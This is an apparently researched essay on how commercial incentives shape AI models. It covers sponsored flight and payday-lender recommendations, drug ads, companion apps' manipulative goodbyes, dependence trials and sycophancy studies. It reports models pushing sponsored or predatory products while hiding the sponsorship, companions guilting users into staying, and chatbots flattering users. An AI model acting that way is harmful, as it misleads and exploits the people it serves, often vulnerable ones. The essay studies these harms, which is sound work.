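The surgeon gets nothing for the extra $750, since the flights are otherwise similar, which weakens any defence of the pattern on the grounds that a surgeon can afford it more easily than a warehouse worker. The comparison also mixes wealth with the reason for travel. The wealthy customers were travelling to a concert, a holiday or a professional retreat, while the poorer ones had a family emergency or a problem with their landlord. The reason for the trip might explain some of the difference, although an emergency is no better reason to choose the cheaper flight than a holiday is.

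### One choice worked through

To find out how much weight the models gave each side, Wu and colleagues added two facts to the task: the customer's total funds and the website's commission. They then defined what each party gains from a purchase:

$$U_{\text{user}} = V - \frac{c}{w}, \qquad U_{\text{company}} = B + rc$$

$V$ is what the flight is worth to the customer, $c$ is its price and $w$ is the customer's wealth. $B$ is the company's basic profit on any sale, and $r$ is its commission rate. $V$ and $B$ are assumed to be the same for both flights, and the company earns commission only on the sponsored one.

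If a sponsored flight costs $1,350, an ordinary one costs $600 and the commission is 10%, the company gains $135 when a customer takes the sponsored flight. The customer pays $750 more. Measured as a share of her wealth, this loss is 15% if she has $5,000 and 0.75% if she has $100,000. By this measure, the same price difference counts twenty times as heavily against the sponsored flight for the poorer customer.

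The dollars and the fractions are on different scales, so the researchers converted each into standard deviations from its average. The probability $P$ that a model recommends the sponsored flight then follows from:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + \beta z_{\text{user}} + \gamma z_{\text{company}}$$

Here $z_{\text{user}}$ and $z_{\text{company}}$ are the converted gains from choosing the sponsored flight, and $a$ sets the model's rate when both are average. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how strongly the model responds to each gain.

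GPT-5.1 with reasoning had an average rate of 33%, which makes $a$ about −0.71. Its $\beta$ was 0.81 and $\gamma$ 0.35. If the flight costs the customer one standard deviation more than average in these terms, the sum falls to −1.52 and the rate to 18%. If only the commission rises by one standard deviation, the sum is −0.36 and the rate is 41%. If both rise by that much, the rate is 24%, which is below the average, so the customer's interest counts for more than the company's in this model.

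Most models showed the same tendency. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can be sensitive to a customer's budget and still have a high baseline rate of recommending the sponsored flight. GPT-5.1 recommended it 93% of the time on average when it answered without reasoning. The formula also fits the data only loosely, and models that almost always recommended the sponsored flight could hardly recommend it more often when the commission was larger.

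Two harder cases tested whether models would recommend a sponsored flight the customer could not afford. When she could afford only the cheaper flight, they recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average. When she could afford neither, the average rose to 32%, possibly because the cheaper flight no longer stood out as the only one she could buy. But buying the sponsored flight would still put her further into debt than buying the cheaper one.

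### What the models left out

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen the cheaper airline and asked the assistant to book it. Although the assistant could have booked it directly, Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored flight every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the customer and on whether the model reasoned first.

The models misled customers mainly by omission. An automated check by GPT-4o found no false statements about either flight's price, times or stops. Among replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, an average of 21% left out its price, mostly because of older or weaker models. An average of 65% did not say that the airline was a sponsor.

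The table compares four leading models. The first two columns cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. The last column comes from a separate experiment on loans.

| Model | Described the sponsored flight more favourably | Did not mention the sponsorship | Suggested a sponsored payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93–97% | 35–38% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 18–51% | 81–99% | 60% or more |
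| Gemini 3 Pro | 3–34% | 65–74% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0–4% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

A model that does well on one measure may do badly on another. Grok promoted the sponsored flight most heavily but was also the most open about the sponsorship. Claude almost never praised the sponsored flight above the one the customer wanted, but it rarely mentioned that the airline was paying. Perhaps a model is less likely to explain a sponsorship when it isn't promoting the product, but the customer still lacks a fact that would help her judge why the model brought up the sponsored flight.

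### Loans for people short of money

The loan experiment is the closest to the café case. Users described financial problems and asked what to do. One was a few hundred dollars short on rent, another could not afford insulin for a younger brother, and a third had gambled away their life savings. The system prompt named two payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, and instructed the model to promote them when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit.

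Wu and colleagues tested whether ten models would suggest predatory lenders. Nine did so at least 60% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next did so every time when they answered with little or no reasoning. The tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, almost never did. The models themselves classed the lenders as predatory when asked, so they probably didn't suggest them out of ignorance.

A similar instruction did less harm when users didn't need the sponsored service. They asked for help with a maths problem, and the prompt listed companies that sell study help. Every model tried to solve the problem itself, which eases the worry that an assistant might withhold help to send people to a sponsor. Some models also added a promotion, including Claude 4.5 Opus in 25% of replies and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%. GPT-5.1 never did, although it was one of the models that often suggested the payday lenders.

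### Were the models just following instructions?

One objection is that the models did what their operator told them. A human employee of a booking site would probably also mention the airlines that pay the site, and a model that ignored every commercial instruction would be useless to a business. The flight experiment's design strengthens this objection. One version of the prompt asked the model to "prioritize displaying" sponsored flights. An ordinary website could do that by listing them above the cheaper ones, but the models had to suggest a single flight, so they could not show both.

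The experiment therefore shows that an operator can make models favour sponsors with one sentence in a system prompt, not that models do so of their own accord. This still matters to a customer who cannot see that sentence.

The objection is weaker for the other results. The prompts did not instruct the models to hide the sponsorship, yet most replies that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose that it was sponsored. The loan prompt allowed promotion only when the model judged that it would benefit the user, so a model could have followed the prompt without ever naming a payday lender. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had the same instructions as the other models, almost never named one.

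Operators can also instruct a model to put the customer first, but this does not always work. Wu and colleagues added a line telling nine of the models to act only in the customer's best interests. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though they often still did not put the customer fully first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. Operators therefore need to test whether such an instruction has the intended effect.

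The role a prompt assigns to a model may also affect its recommendations. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?*, call this influence "role-induced sponsorship bias". All the prompts in the flight experiment gave the model a job on the booking site's side. An assistant working for the traveller might behave differently on the same site.

### An ad without any instruction

*Ad-verse Effects*, published in November 2026 by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, tested how drug advertisements affect AI models' treatment recommendations. Nobody told the models to favour anything, so the objection about instructions does not apply. The researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each model saw a case either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug ad, with the same patient and available treatments. Shryock (2026)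 reports the results in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*.

Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% of the time with it. In four cases the models went from never choosing it to always choosing it. In a sample of free-text answers, only 29.9% mentioned the ad, though more of them repeated information or claims from it.

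Much of the shift was between medically appropriate treatments. Ads did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs, so the study does not show that advertising makes AI advice unsafe. It also did not track what patients or doctors did next. But a doctor who checked any one answer would probably have found nothing wrong. Detecting the influence requires comparing many answers with and without the ad, which a patient cannot do.

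The result does not apply directly to ads in ChatGPT, because the model normally cannot see them. But a user who wants to know more about an ad can select "Ask ChatGPT", which passes that ad to the model. OpenAI says advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's answer. The Mount Sinai test suggests that the ad's text might influence it, even if the advertiser has no other access to the model.

Ads can also reach a model through the tools it uses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) is a measurement study of servers that connect AI agents to outside services and also send them ads. If the woman asked an agent to search for lenders, the agent might read such ads along with the interest rates, but she would see only its conclusion.

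### Whether people notice

Tang, Sun and colleagues tested whether users spot a sales pitch and discount it, in a study with 179 participants. Their system assigned each conversation to one of 576 topics, chose a related product and had GPT-4o work that product into the answer. It picked at random from ten possible advertisers to imitate an auction. One group used a chatbot without ads, another saw unlabelled ads, and a third saw ads with a disclosure.

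Even with the disclosure, 49.15% of participants did not notice any ads. That percentage matches 29 of 59 people, so it could easily differ by several points in another sample. Many people noticed the product mentions but did not think of them as advertising.

Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. The study doesn't establish why, but a named product can make a suggestion sound more specific. Once people learned about the advertising, they described it as manipulative and intrusive. Some asked the chatbot for more information, and very few clicked on the disclosure.

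Tang and colleagues put ads inside the answers, whereas ChatGPT's current ads appear below them, so their results are a better guide to sponsored recommendations like those on the booking site. Approval ratings would also be a poor safeguard against such recommendations. A provider that trained on these ratings could end up rewarding hidden advertising, much as training on thumbs-up data rewarded flattery in GPT-4o.

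### Whether people follow the recommendation

A biased recommendation costs a customer money only if she follows it. The customers in the flight experiment were invented, and the Mount Sinai team did not examine patients' decisions, so neither study shows how often people would follow such recommendations. Wu and colleagues cite research in which language models persuaded people on policy issues, but none of it tested a choice between two products.

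Purchases may be easier to influence than political views, which may have years of reasons and loyalties behind them. A traveller usually has no settled view about two airlines and has asked the assistant to choose, so she may take the flight it suggests without having to change her beliefs. The woman with the café is in a similar position if she has never compared lenders.

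## How revenue from continued use affects emotional support

A provider can also earn money from the woman with the café even if she buys nothing it recommends. If she has a subscription, it earns money each time she renews, and if she uses a free version with ads, it may earn more the longer she stays. Good emotional support can reduce both kinds of income, because once she has told her husband about the job and is seeing her friends again, she may not need to talk to a chatbot in the evenings.

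### What a returning user is worth

Suppose a companion app costs 20 dollars a month, and a user has the same chance $c$ of cancelling at the end of each month. She then stays for $1/c$ months on average, so the company can expect to earn this many dollars from her:

$$\text{income from one user} = \frac{20}{c}$$

If a subscriber who pays $20 a month has a 5% chance of cancelling each month, she stays for 20 months on average and pays $400. If the app's support helps her rebuild her social life and her monthly chance of cancelling rises to 10% as a result, the company's expected income from her falls by half, to $200.

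The conflict is limited because people leave an app that does not help them, and a user who feels better may recommend it to others. It also depends on how the company charges. Under a flat subscription, a long conversation uses computing power without bringing in extra revenue, so the provider gains more from renewals than from hours of use. With advertising, revenue also rises with hours of use.

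Combining roles may weaken this particular conflict. A user who is no longer lonely may cancel a companion app but keep her subscription to a general assistant because she still wants help with spreadsheets and tax forms. The general assistant's provider therefore risks less revenue when the assistant suggests that she phone a friend.

### From retention figures to design choices

A company can make its product harder to leave without anyone intending to. Suppose it gives two versions of a chatbot to different groups of users, counts how many still use it after a month and keeps the version that retained more. If it repeats this often enough, it will select whatever brings people back, which could be good conversation or a sense of guilt about leaving. The company can't tell which unless it also measures how users are doing.

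*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) names one companion chatbot, XiaoIce, whose makers explicitly optimised it for engagement. There is no comparable public evidence that the maker of a general assistant has set such a target, but OpenAI did include usage among its measures when it evaluated its sycophantic update of April 2025.

Several common features can both help the user and increase retention. Memory saves the woman from explaining her job loss again every evening. It also makes switching to another product less attractive, especially if the system remembers her café plans and debts as well as her feelings. A persona with a name and a steady character makes conversation easier, but she may miss it if she stops using the product. A question at the end of a reply may help her think, or may only prolong the conversation. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral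 Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that providers use features such as memory, named personas and gradually increasing intimacy to encourage the trust and reliance people expect in personal relationships.

Knox and colleagues also point out that these relationships have no natural end. A companion never moves away or grows old, and a company that earns from retention has little reason to design an ending. Knox and colleagues cite as an exception some Tamagotchis, digital pets of the 1990s, which grew up, found a partner and left their owner without dying. They suggest that designers could similarly make a companion less demanding over time, but they have not tested this idea.

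### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

A company's motives are hard to infer from features that also help the user. A chatbot's reply to a goodbye is better evidence of them, because the user has just said that she wants to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two other datasets. The share could exceed half in long conversations.

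The researchers then tested six companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with the companion and said goodbye. The researchers counted the companion's reply to the goodbye as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, ignored the goodbye or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving.

Five of the apps replied manipulatively in 37.4% of cases on average. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never replied manipulatively. It focuses on well-being, and its maker is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose. This suggests that such replies are avoidable, although a comparison of six apps cannot show that the business model explains the difference. Chai carries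 ads, like PolyBuzz and Talkie, yet its rate was much lower. Clingy replies may also come from romantic fiction in the training text or, on apps where users create the characters, from a character's description.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes, then send a goodbye. The companion responded with a randomly chosen type of reply, and people could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table gives the averages.

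| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to leave it | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

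Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one, and because people were randomly assigned, the replies can be said to have caused the difference. The increase of up to 14 times given in the paper's summary roughly matches the rise in the number of messages. Time rose about sixfold at most, to just over a minute and a half.

People kept replying to the hint out of curiosity and to several other replies out of anger, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 participants who sent at least one more message, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One offered to talk again after eight in the evening, even though the companion had just "grabbed" their arm.

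Customers said they would quit the service after the plea and the arm-grabbing, but the hint, which kept people longest, did not raise their intention to quit. A company that watched only its retention figures would therefore have a reason to drop the crudest replies and keep the hint. In another experiment, the hint worked about equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long acquaintance.

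These experiments measured minutes of use on a single day. They don't show that manipulative goodbyes bring people back the next week or make them emotionally dependent, meaning that they rely on the system for comfort so much that they are distressed without it or lose other support. The app survey also covered only dedicated companions, not general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude.

### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

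The best evidence on a general-purpose assistant comes from a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. Some people chose their own topics, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

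People assigned personal topics ended the month slightly lonelier but slightly less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who chose their own topics (regression coefficients of 0.03 and −0.06, respectively). These differences faded among people who talked for longer each day. Daily use was more strongly linked to dependence among people assigned impersonal topics than among those who chose their own. Emotional dependence may therefore develop without emotional conversations, which matters for an assistant that people first use for practical tasks.

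After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. The adjustment makes this comparison less reliable, however, because the version people were assigned also affected how long they used it. Those with the expressive voice averaged more than six minutes a day, while those using text averaged a little over four.

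The trial's most widely relevant finding is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But this is also the trial's weakest evidence of cause, because participants chose how long to talk. A person whose month was going badly might have used ChatGPT more for that reason. Most participants also showed very little dependence. The average after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

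### When people like a chatbot less and want it more

Fang and colleagues varied the topic and the voice. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly the model itself sought a relationship. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They used an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, and found a direction $v$ in its internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, expressing emotion, claiming personal experiences and showing an interest in the user's life. They then adjusted the activity $h$ as the model wrote:

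$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

The setting $\lambda$ ranged from −1, which made the model cold and formal, to +1, which made it intensely personal. At zero the model behaved as usual.

For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional or political topics, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. The main comparison was between the relationship-seeking versions (above zero) and relationship-avoiding ones (below zero).

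People initially found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to about 4 points, partly because people had warmed to the formal versions. People never rated the relationship-seeking versions as significantly more helpful. Yet these versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points over the month, and this difference grew over time. They also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by almost 6 points.

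Kirk and colleagues describe a split between liking an AI model and wanting it, which also occurs in addiction. Over the month, 23% of participants came to like the model less but became sadder about parting from it. The researchers estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of one that avoids relationships. The estimate was one for every 11 when they compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model against political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern is an early sign of possible dependence but is not enough to diagnose it.

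After a month, relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on people's emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social contact). People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be a missed benefit more than a harm. Compared with a separate group who talked to the model only once, people who discussed politics had improved and people who discussed emotions had stayed about the same. That comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

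Memory had little effect on most outcomes in the trial, although participants clearly noticed when the model remembered them. This complicates the view that memory creates attachment. Relationship-seeking versions without memory still made conversations feel personalised. Perhaps a month is too short for memory to matter, or perhaps attachment depends mostly on a warm manner.

Attachment peaked at a moderate relationship-seeking setting, near 0.5, and the strongest settings put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model of 2025 had a setting of about 0.28. A provider that trains on people's first reactions would overestimate how much they will enjoy a relationship-seeking model after a month. Rewarding the replies people preferred at the start could be enough to create a product that they keep wanting even as they like it less.

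The two trials seem to disagree about personal conversation, which lowered dependence in one and increased attachment in the other, but they used different measures and comparisons. Fang and colleagues measured need and distress, and compared personal conversation with free conversation, which could itself be personal. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance by 8.6 points compared with politics. Their measure of reliance included acting on the model's advice, so it also covered part of the adviser role.

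### Confiding in characters on Character.AI

People in both trials talked for a few minutes a day because researchers had asked them to. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had chosen to use a companion product, Character.AI, where people talk to characters that they or others have created. Of these, 237 also donated their chats.

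12% of respondents gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. Those who used the app mainly for companionship had lower well-being than the others. The difference was about as large as the one between single people and everyone else in the same analysis.

Among people who mainly sought companionship, those who disclosed more about themselves had lower well-being, while among other users, those who disclosed more had slightly higher well-being. Intensive use was also associated with higher well-being among other users, but the coefficients imply almost no association among companionship seekers. These differences appeared when Zhang and colleagues grouped people by their stated reason for using the app, but were not significant when they grouped people by how they described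 the relationship.

The results are correlations, so they cannot show that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, as Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) says. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already feel bad may be more likely to look for a companion and have more distressing things to tell it. In chats where users disclosed a lot, about 61% of the topics involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. Someone in that state would probably have reported low well-being with or without the app.

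Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. The link between a small social circle and low well-being was no weaker among people who used chatbots this way. It should have been weaker if chatbots made up for the missing people. This counts against the idea that a chatbot can substitute for friends, although it does not rule out that some users would have been worse off without one.

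### Evidence that companions help

Talking to AI companions can also help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which these conversations eased loneliness, largely because people felt heard. In part of that research, people talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The relief may be strongest at first. In the month-long British trial, people felt more understood by relationship-seeking versions than by formal ones, by about 10 points, but the feeling declined over time.

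That trial also found that people felt better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a formal one, by an average of 2.5 points, though the advantage shrank over time. A temporary lift in mood can still be worth having. Most people would value a film or a phone call even if their mental health was unchanged a month later, and the woman who has just lost her job may mainly want to get through the evening.

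Loneliness fell slightly on average in the ChatGPT trial, though people also socialised less. All of the participants used ChatGPT, so the fall in loneliness could have come from the season or from taking part in a study. Neither month-long trial randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot, which limits the evidence for both benefit and harm. The results still suggest that using a chatbot for a few minutes a day has little lasting effect on the average person's loneliness.

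Average effects can hide large benefits for some companion users and harm to others. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), which combined social media data with 18 interviews, found signs of both. After people began using companions, their posts expressed more grief and focused more on relationships, but also contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Interviewees described emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations, but also over-reliance and withdrawal.

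Some support, such as rehearsing a conversation, can make the system less necessary. The woman could practise telling her husband about the job, then close the chat and tell him. Zhang and colleagues also note that chatbots designed for therapy have had positive results, so a system's design and purpose probably matter more than the fact that people confide in it.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A user who depends on a companion is also exposed to company decisions that have nothing to do with her. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although some users had become attached to the older model. After many complaints from paying customers, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). It restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's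 *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to newer models and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It had since improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust how warm the models sounded. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

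These are ordinary reasons for discontinuing a product, but 0.1% of 100 million daily users, for example, would still be 100,000 people. Many of them probably liked the model's writing. Others wanted the same companion back, and a cheaper or more capable model couldn't give them that. Before the final withdrawal, some users were building their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

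In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied people who had formed relationships with general assistants, mostly ChatGPT. They analysed almost 42,000 Reddit posts and comments, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Participants found changes by the AI companies more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. Some wrote instructions to recreate a companion's behaviour after an update, and others tried to move the companion to another company's chatbot. The researchers recruited from communities for people with AI companions, so the study doesn't show how common these experiences are.

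The reversal in August fits the retention incentive, since paying customers complained and got the model back. The final withdrawal fits it less well, because a company that cared only about keeping its most attached users would have kept GPT-4o. OpenAI put the product as a whole first, and those users were a tiny minority of its users. A provider can therefore benefit from users' attachment to a model without having a strong commercial reason to keep that model. GPT-5.1, one of the replacements that OpenAI had given a better personality in response to the complaints, itself left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

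### The provider's power to change a companion

Lange says a provider has "unilateral relationship revision power" when it can change how a companion behaves from outside the relationship, so that the user cannot hold the provider to account within the relationship. The argument does not depend on whether the AI has feelings or could be a real friend.

When the company Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023, users found that companions they had known for months had become "cold" and "distant". Lange contrasts this with a human friendship, where you can ask a friend why she has become cold, and she can explain or apologise. Replika users could complain only to the companion, which had not made the decision, or to Luka, as customers. Lange thinks that even a reversal would not repair the relationship, because it would be another product decision by the same company.

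Earp and colleagues compared AI companions to nannies, whose employers also shape the relationship from outside. Lange replies that parents can change a nanny's duties or dismiss her, but cannot change her temperament overnight. If they hire someone else, the child knows it is a different person. A provider, however, can replace the model behind a companion while the name, chat history and subscription stay the same.

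Lange objects to this power only when it is combined with a design that encourages people to expect the commitment of a personal relationship. A companion that says "I'll always be here for you" creates an expectation that its provider may have no intention of meeting. Telling users in the terms of service that the companion is a product does not remove the objection, because the design still encourages them to rely on it as they would on a person. But the objection can be outweighed, for example by the good such designs do.

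The argument applies less strongly to a general assistant, which users may turn into a companion even if the provider did not design it as one. Lange holds that a provider that foresees and allows this still takes on some responsibility. The provider should either steer users away from such relationships or accept the obligations that come with them, including advance notice of personality changes.

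However, users sometimes need the provider to have this power. OpenAI used it to withdraw the sycophantic update of April 2025 within days, and a provider should change a companion that encourages self-harm even if a user has grown fond of its personality. Lange's argument is therefore a stronger case for notice and outside checks than against changing companions at all. A companion that runs on the user's own computer, under her control, would avoid the problem as Lange defines it, but she would then have to notice for herself when its support was harming her.

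## How agreeable advice affects judgment and reliance

Users may struggle to notice when a chatbot's support is harming them, because flattery can feel like good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that flattering replies left people less willing to apologise after a quarrel than critical replies did, but people rated the flattering replies as better. Later experiments, some with real money at stake, suggest that agreeable advice is less harmful in some settings than this result implies.

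### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models affirmed something the user had done or planned to do. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open models from other developers. The researchers used three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where members vote on who is to blame in a dispute. Members had blamed the poster in all 2,000. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

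On average, the models affirmed the user in 51% of the Reddit disputes and 47% of the harmful acts. The overall gap between AI and humans only makes sense as 49 percentage points, although the published summary says that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports this as "49 percent more likely". On the advice requests, people affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%, more than twice as often. On the Reddit disputes, the human rate was zero, so a relative increase cannot be calculated.

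The rates cover only replies that explicitly took a position on the user's action. The median model did this for 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. The 87% therefore doesn't measure how often models flattered people who asked for advice.

### What one agreeable reply did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes in which voters had blamed the poster. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the voters, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much flattering responses changed participants' answers on seven-point scales, compared with critical ones.

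| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's stated source (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant steps such as apologising or changing one's behaviour. The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. In an exploratory analysis of the messages people wrote, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

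Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also had more trust in the flattering chatbot's competence and honesty, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

### Why a neutral tone and an AI label did not help

In one experiment, participants read the same verdict in either a warm, informal style or a plain, machine-like one. Style did not significantly affect how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. In another experiment, AI wrote every reply, but some participants were told that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but flattery affected their judgment about as much either way.

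The influence probably came from the content of the replies. Flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and neither a plain style nor a label adds it. If the woman with the café asks about a quarrel with her husband, a label gives her a reason to doubt the answer, but she still doesn't know how he sees the quarrel. Participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair", and the more objective they thought the adviser was, the more its flattery affected them.

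In the earlier experiments on warmth, training models to sound warmer also changed what they said. Here the verdict stayed the same, and a warmer tone alone had no clear effect on people's judgment.

### Which humans to compare with

A Reddit forum known for blunt verdicts may be a poor standard for how often an adviser should agree. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the study's human baselines in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, arguing that people are also likely to be sycophantic in real social life (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng also warned that reducing flattery could make a system seem less empathetic, as happened when Pulipaka and colleagues told models to put accuracy first.

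In their reply, also headed *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that the right comparison depends on the AI's role. Users often treat one system as filling several roles, so no single human baseline fits. They defended their comparison as a test of whether a supposedly neutral outsider takes the user's side, and said the findings also held when paid online workers gave the verdicts. They left open whether friends or relatives would flatter more or less than these strangers.

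Popular Reddit advice isn't necessarily better advice, either. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI-generated advice on well-being above the top-voted Reddit answers.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave human and AI advisers the same job instead of using Reddit. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The AI was still much more agreeable, affirming what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers.

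But the advice made no clear difference to how much people donated. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. People still rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy.

The AI also adapted its recommendations to the people it advised. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Asking a model for its opinion in isolation may therefore be a poor way to predict what it will advise a particular user to do.

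### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Cheng and colleagues compared flattering replies with disapproving ones, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, the flattering chatbot had not made people blame the other person in the conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng also worked on this study.

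Comparing people who consult a chatbot with people who don't shows whether the first group would have been better off deciding alone. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty. Some were financial, such as dividing money between a savings account and a share fund or estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

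The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions, such as towards shares or towards savings, moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average across the thirty decisions. People also became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

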